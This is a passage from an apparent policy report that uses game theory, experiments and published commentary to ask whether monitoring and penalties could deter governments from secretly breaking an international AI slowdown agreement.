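A serious violation was discovered in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. China tightened enforcement against illegal producers, and emissions fell again without trade sanctions. Chayes and Chayes would expect this kind of result when private firms, rather than a national government, commit the violation.

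The middle-power AI agreement relies on similar trade limits, which could work well on countries that import chips or AI services. Countries gave up little by joining the CFC treaty, because chemical companies could sell substitutes. But a government that believes superintelligence would give it lasting dominance won't regard ordinary AI products as a substitute. Trade limits would also have less effect on a country that can make its own chips or copy software from abroad.

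### People who pay to punish strangers

Historical cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of punishment. Experiments can isolate it, although their subjects are usually students playing for modest sums. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students in groups of four. Each student received 20 money units and could invest any of them in a shared project. Every unit invested returned 0.4 to each member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the investor lost 0.6. Each student finished with 32 units if everyone invested everything, and with 20 if nobody invested.

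The students played six rounds in which they could punish one another and six in which they could not. A student could pay one unit to take three from another. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Punishers therefore could not benefit later from a target's better behavior, and a purely selfish player would never have punished.

Yet 84 percent of the students punished someone at least once. About three-quarters of the punishments came from students who had invested more than average and fell on those who had invested less. 59 percent of students invested nothing in the last round without punishment, while 39 percent invested everything in the last round with it. Investment rose as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had used it, so the students evidently took the threat seriously.

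These results suggest that anger at cheats can make a threat credible even when carrying it out isn't in the punisher's interest. Voters and leaders might feel the same anger at a government that had secretly endangered everyone. But the targets in this experiment could not retaliate. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), the economist Nikos Nikiforakis ran a version in which targets could. They retaliated against about a quarter of the punishments, cooperators became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish at all. An AI superpower would be able to retaliate, so Nikiforakis's experiment is probably the better guide to how its rivals would behave.

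### A danger line that nobody can see

Scott Barrett, whose theory predicts a limit on how many countries a treaty can hold together, also studied cooperation in the laboratory. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), he and the economist Astrid Dannenberg asked groups of ten students to prevent a catastrophe. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few, every member lost €15.

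In some groups, the students knew that they needed exactly 150 chips to avoid the catastrophe. If each student contributed 15, nobody could gain by contributing less, because keeping one expensive chip saved €1 but caused a loss of more than €15. Most of these groups avoided the catastrophe. Groups also usually avoided it when the size of the loss was uncertain.

Cooperation collapsed in other groups, which knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to its contributor. With the €0.05 return, the contributor gained €0.20, far less than the €1 that an expensive chip cost. The group as a whole gained €2, so the ten would have done best if everyone had contributed everything. The students could announce targets and make nonbinding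 pledges beforehand, but they tended to contribute less than they had pledged.

Narrowing the uncertainty can restore cooperation, but only if the range becomes quite narrow. If the range is w chips wide, an expensive chip is worth contributing when 15/w + 0.05 is at least 1, so w can't exceed about 16. In a 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg confirmed that behavior differs sharply between the two sides of such a dividing line.

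Nobody knows how much computing power, or which research advance, would make AI uncontrollable. So each government can tell itself that one more training run will probably be safe, much as a student could keep one more chip. Unlike the students, governments also disagree about whether the catastrophe is real.

A treaty can set an exact legal limit, such as the 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft, even though the danger threshold is unknown. Without a penalty, that limit would be like the students' announced targets, which they had little reason to meet. A penalty could give countries a reason to comply. In the experiment, holding back one expensive chip saved a student €1 and lost them €0.20, so a guaranteed fine of more than €0.80 per chip held back would have made full contribution the better choice. Imposing the fine would have required knowing only how many chips each student had contributed,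 not where the real threshold was.

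## Would a violation be caught and answered in time?

Signatories to an AI agreement would have to find a secret violation before they could punish it, and they might find it too late. The response window runs from the start of the violation until responding to it no longer helps.

Gan calculates how long this window might be when two countries agree to a pause, and how much monitoring they would need to catch a violation within it. In the model, the window shrinks even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips.

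### Why a paused leader stays ahead

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both move along a scale from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would cover the whole scale in 18 months.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

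Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, which helps a leader that stops. Suppose the follower at first closes a sixth of the original gap per month, with four-fifths of that speed coming from diffusion. Once the gap has halved, diffusion is half as fast, and the follower closes a tenth of the original gap per month. Just before it draws level, it closes a thirtieth per month. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months, compared with six at a constant speed.

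More generally, let G be the gap when the leader stops, a the distance the follower's own research covers each month, and λ the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If a and λ stay constant, the number of months the follower needs is

**ln(1 + λG/a) / λ.**

The more the follower depends on diffusion, the longer it takes to catch up relative to the original lead. Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which describes its own proposals as less polished than *AI 2040*. The full model then implies that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share Gan infers rather than measures. If catching up still took 12 months, the simple formula would put the share at 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

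### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country improves its AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, and that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 can therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. The time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it starts cheating on the first day to 8.61 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

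The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its program. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example. Because the catch-up time shrinks during the pause, a monitoring system can become too slow even if its detection speed stays the same. Inspectors who took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the follower began cheating in month 12, they would find out more than a month after it had overtaken the leader.

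A follower that overtakes a paused leader can still lose the race. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's frozen level but then has nothing left to copy. A leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The window is therefore the right measure only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower could use it to gain a lasting advantage.

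### When the leader would restart

A finding deters nobody unless the leader would act on it. Gan's Proposition 3 gives the condition for restarting to be the better choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of catastrophe when one country and two countries advance, K the value of the control that a country wins back by racing, c the extra cost of development, and Y the value of survival. The leader restarts if

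**(1 − p₂)K > c + (p₂ − p₁)Y.**

In the running example the two sides are 1.2 and 0.8, so the threat is credible.

The leader's threat to respond to a violation by racing would not be credible at the level of danger in the scenario from which Gan takes the technical assumptions. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, well above the 53 percent at which the threat fails in the running example. No amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows the leader would rather keep waiting than race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With the main example's monitoring costs, the agreement is then sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

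Before month 6.1, such governments could not credibly threaten a race, so they would need another punishment, such as an embargo.

### How much monitoring deters, and how much states would buy

Gan supposes that once a country starts cheating, inspectors find conclusive evidence at random, on average m times a month. If the window is w months long, the violator escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). Deterrence without an added penalty takes about a 32 percent chance of timely detection, as in the one-shot gamble, which means that

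**m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w.**

With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.0319 findings per month, or about one every 31 months. Halving the window doubles this minimum.

The second limit is what the two countries will pay. In the example, monitoring costs each of them 27m, and each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. Neither will agree to a system that costs more than it gains, so

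**m ≤ (C − R) / 27 = 0.0556.**

Under Proposition 4, an agreement can hold only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions. Meeting both requires a window of at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The table shows how the example develops.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed to deter (findings per month) | Each country's payoff after paying for it |
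|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9. Even before then, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so meeting the condition makes it possible for an agreement to hold but doesn't guarantee it.

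At the highest level of monitoring both countries would pay for, inspectors would have only a 49 percent chance of catching in time a breakout that began on the first day. By month 24, that chance falls to 27 percent. To catch nine in ten breakouts at the start, the countries would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either would buy.

### How far the dates depend on the inputs

Gan describes the dates as boundaries for particular inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The physical model determines how fast the window shrinks, but the critical window depends on the chosen payoffs and monitoring cost. Changing one input at a time moves the last sustainable month a long way.

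| Change to the main example | Last sustainable month |
|---|---|
| **No change** | 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never sustainable |
| **Restarting takes one month** | 14.8 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **The follower matches the leader's safety research** | 25.5 |
| **The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half** | 10.8 |
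| **The full scale takes 36 months at top speed, not 18** | 19.1 |

Month 31.8 is as late as the game can run. After that, the pause would end before a breakout could succeed.

The main example also fixes the leader's window at 12 months, although a leader that cheated would benefit from growing compute too. If a cheating leader needed 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, its window would shrink faster than the follower's, and the agreement would be sustainable only until month 12.4. An agreement between the United States and China would have to deter both, so this case may be more relevant.

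### Adding joint punishment to the model

Gan's game ends once the leader has responded to a finding. The two countries can return to the race, but nobody can punish the violator further or stop its project. The following extension is this report's own calculation, not Gan's.

Suppose that a violator caught in time gets R − F instead of R. Cheating then doesn't pay if

C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))(R − F).

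Solving for mw gives

**mw ≥ ln[(T − R + F) / (C − R + F)].**

For F = 1, the right side is ln(3.2 / 2.5), or 0.247. The penalty doesn't change what states will pay for monitoring, because nobody has to impose it while everyone complies. The critical window therefore falls from 6.89 months to 0.247 / 0.0556, or about 4.4 months. With Gan's figures for the shrinking window, the last month in which the agreement can be sustained moves from 18.9 to about 30.6.

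This assumes that the other signatories will certainly impose the penalty after a timely finding. If the violator thinks the chance of that is only 50%, F is 0.5, the critical window is 5.4 months, and the last month is about 25.6. Halving the monitoring cost would lower the critical window as much as a certain penalty of about 1.8.

States could also use the penalty to spend less on inspections. At the start of the pause, a penalty of 1 would cut each country's monitoring costs from 0.86 to 0.56. But with less monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 78 percent of the time, up from 68 percent. Signatories worried about a reckless government would do better to maintain inspections and use the penalty as an additional deterrent.

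Joint punishment can also slow the response. Suppose a treaty barred the cheated state from restarting until the others agreed on a response. If that took a month, as the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran does, the last sustainable month would fall from 30.6 to about 25.5. If it took more than about two and a half months, the agreement would expire sooner than one with no penalty and an immediate restart. A treaty could avoid this delay by letting the cheated state restart at once while the others decide on the penalty.

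### When the rivals are nearly equal

In the main example, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, so its progress slows sharply when there is nothing left to copy. A follower with more research capacity would not slow so sharply.

If the two countries are equally advanced, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats. Gan therefore asks how long a violator's lead would have to be for the breakout to be decisive. The last column below adds the penalty, using the extension and Gan's formulas for the window.

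| The rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last sustainable month, no added penalty | Last sustainable month, F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follower six months behind, mostly copying** | 12.0 | 18.9 | 30.6 |
| **Follower six months behind, half the leader's compute, no copying** | 6.0 | Never | 6.0 |
| **Follower six months behind, equal compute, no copying** | 4.4 | Never | Only at the very start |
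| **Equals, a six-month lead is decisive** | 6.0 | Never | 6.0 |
| **Equals, a nine-month lead is decisive** | 9.0 | 5.7 | 14.6 |
| **Equals, a 12-month lead is decisive** | 12.0 | 12.4 | 21.3 |

When rivals are nearly equal, the penalty can determine whether an agreement is possible. But the new agreements it makes possible last six months at most, much less than the five-year pause in Plan A. Longer pauses between such rivals would also need cheaper monitoring or a limit on compute growth.

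### Dry tinder

The dry tinder objection to Plan A implies that the window could shrink to days. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Tom Davidson, who is otherwise sympathetic to the plan, compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

In the Plan A scenario, software progress pauses around 2030, but the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than without the buildup. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. A year of progress could then take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

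Gan's assumptions are much milder. In that model, three years of growth multiply compute by 64, close to Forethought's figure, but research becomes only eight times faster instead of 25.

Under Plan A, companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A violator could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. More countries and companies could attempt a breakout as they acquired enough chips, and each might go first for fear that another would.

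How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can't make things much worse. But if a lack of compute would otherwise have prevented a sudden explosion, the buildup could create a danger that didn't exist before.

When the window is as short as half a month, harsher punishment is a poor substitute for faster detection. In the running example, deterring cheating would then require 0.77 findings per month, nearly 14 times what either country would pay for. A penalty of 1 would lower this only to 0.49. With the monitoring that the countries would pay for, the penalty would have to be about 23, or seven times the value of a successful breakout.

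Forethought doubts that the threat to destroy a violator's data centers would solve the problem. If detection took several days, the violator could copy its models and research elsewhere before it lost the chips, and keep its head start. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanisms or prepared troops to defend the sites. The other government might spend crucial days deciding what to do. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could be allowed to bomb the data centers without waiting for human approval. That would remove the delay, but a false alarm would then lead straight to an attack.

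Plan A would also narrow the gap in compute between the rivals. Forethought puts the American share of the world's compute at 80 percent before the deal and 35 percent in 2040, and the Chinese share at 8 percent and 20 percent. In Gan's model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the ratio before the deal, has about a third of its research capacity if both devote the same share of their chips to research. If that follower is six months behind, an agreement without an added penalty would last until somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8. If the follower has more than half the leader's compute, as China would in 2040, it could not be deterred on terms both sides would accept.

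### Could a year of progress fit into a day?

One commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that a violator could fit a year of progress into a day, because research needs more than compute. If an experiment takes a week to produce results, more chips won't make it finish sooner. The violator would have to find ways around nearly every such bottleneck at once, with no time to test whether they worked.

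This is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure, but the window would still be short. If a breakout needed ten experiments in sequence and each took a week, the others would have about 2.3 months, which is only half the critical window with a penalty of 1.

Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and factories, then let capabilities improve slowly through better software. If the deal failed, there would then be much less hardware for a sudden race. But more compute may be a safer route to strong AI than better algorithms, because large models can reason in text that people can read, while a smaller model might have to use an unreadable internal code. Forethought still leans toward starting with software, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them.

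The AI Futures Project takes the objection seriously. Its *Additional research for Plan A* suggests working out a version of the plan that mainly limits compute, which it says would be easier to enforce. In the discussion below it, a defender of the original design points out that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. The choice is therefore between a faster breakout at a known site and an easier breakout at a hidden one.

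### Catching cheats at declared sites

A government that misused its declared data centers would have a lot of compute, but inspectors would be close by. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors inside AI companies and data centers, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

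Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Automatic checks on a chip's location, for instance by timing its replies to a signal, would need new chips or an added processor. But a chip can do forbidden work without being moved, so inspectors also need to know what it is computing.

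Tools for that are less advanced. Barnett writes that they must get beyond prototypes and demonstrations and be able to withstand attacks by governments. If states didn't trust the tools, they could switch off their chips and let the other side check that the chips had no power. Inspectors could then notice a violation as soon as someone turned the power back on, but everyone would lose the economic benefits of running AI.

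Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes verification technology as at the pilot stage in August 2026. Amodo, which is building some of this technology, would combine it with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) finds that many agreements look verifiable, and that with serious effort states could check compliance with rules for large data centers within a few years.

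Combining methods can help even if each is weak. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likens them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose three methods would each catch a fifth of violations in time. If their failures were independent, together they would catch 49 percent, well above the 32 percent needed for deterrence. But a government that bribed the inspectors or broke into the monitoring network might defeat all three at once.

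### Catching cheats at hidden sites

An undeclared data center is harder to find. Plan A's supporting research, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before accounting for the chance of later discovery.

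Barnett sees smuggling as a particular problem because smuggled chips leave no formal records. Military sites are another, because governments may refuse to open them. But fairly few people can advance the most capable AI, so other governments might notice if a secret program recruited several of them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan also expects a hidden project to have trouble staying secret.

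A hidden project with 1 percent of the world's chips would be slow at first, but better algorithms could make up the difference. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. At those rates, 1 percent of the chips could do the work of today's entire stock in a little over four years at the slow end, or just over one year at the fast end. Limits on research should slow this progress, but only if states can enforce them.

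States that want to prevent a dangerous system from existing also face an earlier deadline. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a small cluster can run it afterward. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to prove that a government has deleted every copy. If inspectors found the project a week after training ended, other states might still have time to restart the race, but it would be too late to prevent the system from existing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses a similarly demanding standard, under which detection is early only if it comes before the violator gains any meaningful advantage.

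No such system has had to catch a determined government, so its detection delay is unknown. Signatories could tolerate a much longer delay in detecting a hidden project than in detecting a violation at a declared site. If a hidden project needed ten years, as Plan A estimates, inspectors would need only about a 4 percent chance of finding it each year to have a 32 percent chance of finding it in time. If a violator could break out in two weeks with its declared chips, inspectors would need a 32 percent chance of catching it within those two weeks.

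## Can any penalty outweigh the prize of superintelligence?

If the prize is large enough, a government may cheat even when inspectors would probably catch it in time. The 32 percent threshold depends on T, the value of an unanswered breakout, which Gan sets at 3.2 without evidence to guide the choice. A government that expected the winner to take everything would assign T a much higher value.

### A prize that ends the contest

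The threat of later punishment works on a government that expects to keep needing the other parties to the agreement. A state that cheats on a trade deal, for example, still needs its trading partners. A breakout that gave lasting dominance would end that dependence, because the winner could ignore an embargo and perhaps defeat anyone who used force. In Gan's game, an unanswered breakout is final, so only what happens before it succeeds can deter the violator.

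If T rises from 3.2 to 20 and the other payoffs stay the same, the detection chance needed to deter cheating rises from 32 percent to 17.5 / 19, or 92 percent. A penalty of 10 lowers it only to 17.5 / 29, or 60 percent. Getting back to 32 percent would take a penalty of 36.

No one could impose such penalties, because a state can't lose more than everything it has. In Gan's payoffs, a state that paid for a race and then lost both its survival and its share of control would end up with −0.8. An open race is worth 1.0, so the harshest possible penalty is 1.8. With T at 20, even that penalty would deter cheating only if the chance of detection were at least 84 percent.

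These figures assume that only a lone winner can enjoy the larger prize. If strategic control is worth more to everyone (25 instead of 4), T is again 20, but states that share control also gain. Mutual compliance is then worth 11.95 and an open race 7.3, and the required chance of detection is 63 percent. That chance never exceeds 70 percent, however valuable control becomes. States therefore have less temptation to cheat on an agreement that protects each state's share of the eventual benefits.

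*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), also finds that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to move first. In the first version of the example, a believable plan to share superintelligence later might raise the value of compliance from 2.5 to 10. That would lower the required chance of detection to 53 percent, further than the impossible penalty of 10 lowers it. But the leading state would have to give up part of its lead. CBS News reports that after the Washington summit in September 2026, Trump said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up".

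### Taking the prize away

The calculation so far assumes that a violator caught in time loses its chance of a breakout. Suppose the others could hurt the violator but could not stop or overtake its project. A violator that they caught would then get T − F, and cheating would not pay only if

**qF ≥ T − C.**

Complying is worth 2.5, so with T at 20, deterring a violation would take a penalty of 17.5 even if detection were certain. Prevention takes away the prize itself, so the violator's loss grows with the prize. The table compares three responses when the chance of timely detection is 90 percent.

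| Response to a violation found in time | Violator's expected payoff | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty of 10, project continues** | 11.0 | 100% |
| **Project stopped, open race resumes** | 2.9 | 10% |
| **Project stopped, penalty of 1** | 2.0 | 10% |

In this example, prevention stops nine attempts in ten, which is not quite enough to deter the violator. Adding a modest penalty makes cheating not worth the risk, whereas a penalty ten times as large had little effect while the project continued.

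Prevention requires much more of the other signatories than punishment does. To reach a 92 percent chance of prevention without a penalty, they could have a 96 percent chance of finding the project in time and a 96 percent chance of stopping it once they had found it. If they then forgave the violator and returned to the agreement, the violator would lose only the extra 0.6 it had spent on development and would still get 1.9. Deterrence would then require a 97 percent chance of prevention. If the violator had also spent nothing extra, only certain prevention would deter it.

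The other parties would also have to act before training finished. Barnett explains that ordinary training already puts many copies of a model on many chips, and that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Tamper-proof records might not reveal every copy, because someone could extract the model through physical signals from the hardware, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. After that, the others would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model.

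Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that threats of sabotage keep the peace only while governments can monitor and disrupt one another's AI projects. Both are probably possible while leading models need many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security at these projects would also have to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get in.

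In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes graded responses, each with a clear trigger. Signatories could stop chip exports or remotely switch off chips already sold. They could also impose tariffs, revoke visas or declare an embargo, and in extreme cases a coalition could threaten force. Against a government that expects to win everything, the steps that disable its computing power should matter far more than tariffs and visas. The violator could prepare for those steps by hiding its data centers, fortifying them or threatening to retaliate.

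### Would the winner dominate?

All of this matters less if superintelligence would not bring lasting dominance. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that superintelligence probably would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons allow a weak state to destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that danger, the state with superintelligence would need either to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once or to block nearly all of them.

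A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and the defender could add decoys. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first try, since nobody can rehearse such an attack. A missile shield would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, and a rival could avoid it by smuggling bombs into the winner's cities. Fearon also doubts that an AI-driven economic boom would help much. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces protect it from invasion by the United States.

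He means this to apply to superintelligence too. Much of the argument rests on limits of hardware, testing and information, which would also constrain a system far more capable than people. He concedes that an AI able to control the minds of a rival's leaders would be an exception. The argument also does not rule out that a winner could gain enormous wealth and influence without conquering anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give other reasons to doubt that the first state to build AGI would achieve dominance. Even Barnett and Scher, who fear extinction, list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the hard problems an American national project would face.

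If Fearon is right, T may be closer to 3.2 than to 20, and the others could still punish a state that had succeeded. With the original payoffs, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the required detection chance to 26 percent if it falls only on violators caught in time, and to 9 percent if it also falls on successful ones. But nuclear weapons would also protect the violator. According to Fearon, American military superiority has given Washington no noticeable ability to make North Korea stop its weapons program. The others would probably punish a nuclear-armed winner economically, but its AI might make it less dependent on trade.

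Governments' expectations may matter more than which side of this debate is correct. As Kreps and colleagues summarize it, Karl Mueller's chapter in their collection stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology. A government might attack a rival's project to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Similarly, it might cheat on an agreement to gain a dominance it would never achieve.

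### When the danger removes the temptation

A breakout that ends in catastrophe wins nothing. If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone, Gan's formula gives

**T = 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8.**

In Gan's example, p₁ is 20 percent. If it exceeds 34 percent, as in the assurance game described earlier, a government no longer wants to cheat on a rival that complies. A bigger prize raises this threshold. In the two versions where T is 20, the threshold is 51 percent if compliance preserves each state's share of the larger prize, and 87 percent if only a lone winner can have it.

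*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic about fear of catastrophe as a deterrent. It argues that in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, a catastrophe would harm all players equally, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to move first. That reasoning suits two states that are both about to finish, but it fits a working agreement less well, because the violator itself creates much of the danger. In Gan's example, advancing alone raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent.

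Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two AI firms that can change speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. When the risk is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

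Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year. If safety research moves at half the racing speed, keeping pace with it would raise profits by 5 percent a year. If racing also brings a constant risk of disaster, firms that start level with safety research do better by both keeping pace with it once that risk passes about 5 percent a year. They need no penalty beyond each other's ability to race. However, this restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems.

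Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a loss of control must seem before states choose a moratorium. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their formulas give the following results for two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race.
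- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

Unequal rivals can behave differently even when they agree about the danger. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both choose the same policy, the leader pauses and the follower races when the ratio is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader has little to gain from racing, but it is the follower's best chance of catching up. In that range, a penalty would have to deter only the follower.

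Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief to later work, but Gan's payoffs can show how much they matter.

If both governments put the danger of a lone advance above 34 percent, neither wants to cheat on a rival that complies. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. The agreement then needs good verification, and joint punishment mainly insures against a change of government.

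If neither government thinks that racing adds any danger, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent in every case. An unanswered breakout is worth 3.7 and an open race 1.9, while compliance is still worth 2.5. Deterring a breakout then requires a 67 percent chance of detecting it, or 43 percent with a penalty of 1. Joint punishment would be necessary but hard to obtain, because each government gains only 0.6 from the agreement, down from 1.5. That gain comes entirely from lower development costs, so governments that expected AI development to pay for itself would have no reason to sign.

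Joint punishment matters most when only one government is afraid. That government doesn't need to be deterred, but the other still values a breakout at 1.2 more than compliance. If the fearful government would rather wait than restart a dangerous race, the violator keeps the prize even if caught. Deterrence then requires qF ≥ 1.2, where q is the chance of detection and F is the penalty, so a 60 percent chance of detection would require a penalty of at least 2. The fearful government would need either help from other states to impose that penalty or a way to stop the project.

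### What governments appear to believe

Many AI researchers are worried, but their risk estimates mostly fall below these thresholds. In surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A 10 percent chance is serious but well below the 34 percent threshold.

Roussel and colleagues think that fear is spreading to governments. They point to the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. They also cite a 2025 poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for a prohibition, and two of the paper's authors work with it. The evidence about governments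 is also dated, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. If he meant this literally, he sees a small danger and an enormous prize, the hardest combination to deter. Before the Washington summit he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In Shenzhen in November he was a little more cautious, calling the technology "almost completely good" but adding, "We have to be careful", according to VOA.

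Xi has spoken more openly about the danger. CBS News reports that he warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But China's government has rejected a slowdown. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that it sees the idea as an American attempt to assert dominance.

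Xi's warnings are therefore weak evidence that China would stop if the United States did. He risked little by making them, and a country that is behind has reason to favor limits on the country ahead. A government that feared superintelligence but feared being cheated more might also give such warnings. Wang says that American officials see risks too but put competition first when they think about China. We cannot tell from these statements how likely either country's leader considers a catastrophe. Based on the public record, a negotiator could not assume that both governments would restrain themselves without a threat.

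### Do worried governments enforce?

Whether Barnett is right that leaders worried enough to restrain themselves would also restrain others depends on what enforcement requires of them.

Very worried governments can't credibly threaten to restart the race. A government that put the danger of advancing alone at 34 percent, just high enough for it to hold back by choice, would respond to a breach by racing only if it thought a two-sided race had less than a 58 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Similarly, the leader in Roussel and colleagues' unequal contest continues its pause while the follower races.

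Greater fear, by contrast, strengthens the case for prevention. With Gan's original risks, a government would accept a loss of up to 0.75 for an even chance of restoring compliance. If it instead puts the danger at 40 percent when one country advances and 80 percent when both do, it would wait rather than race. Waiting is worth 0.4 and restored compliance is worth 2.5, so the government would accept a loss of up to 1.05 for the same even chance. Barnett's inference holds in this case, unless the action brings a risk of war that the government fears just as much.

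Fear gives governments less reason to punish a violator that has already stopped its project, because sanctions then remove no immediate danger. A frightened government could reasonably prefer to use its influence to get inspectors back in.

A government might also comply for reasons other than fear of superintelligence, such as because it expects to lose a race or because the other signatories have threatened it with sanctions. If penalties persuade such governments to join, we can infer little from their compliance about whether they would help punish another state. Barnett's argument applies best to states that would hold back without any threat, and many of those could not stop an American or Chinese project by themselves.

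## What harsh penalties cost the agreement

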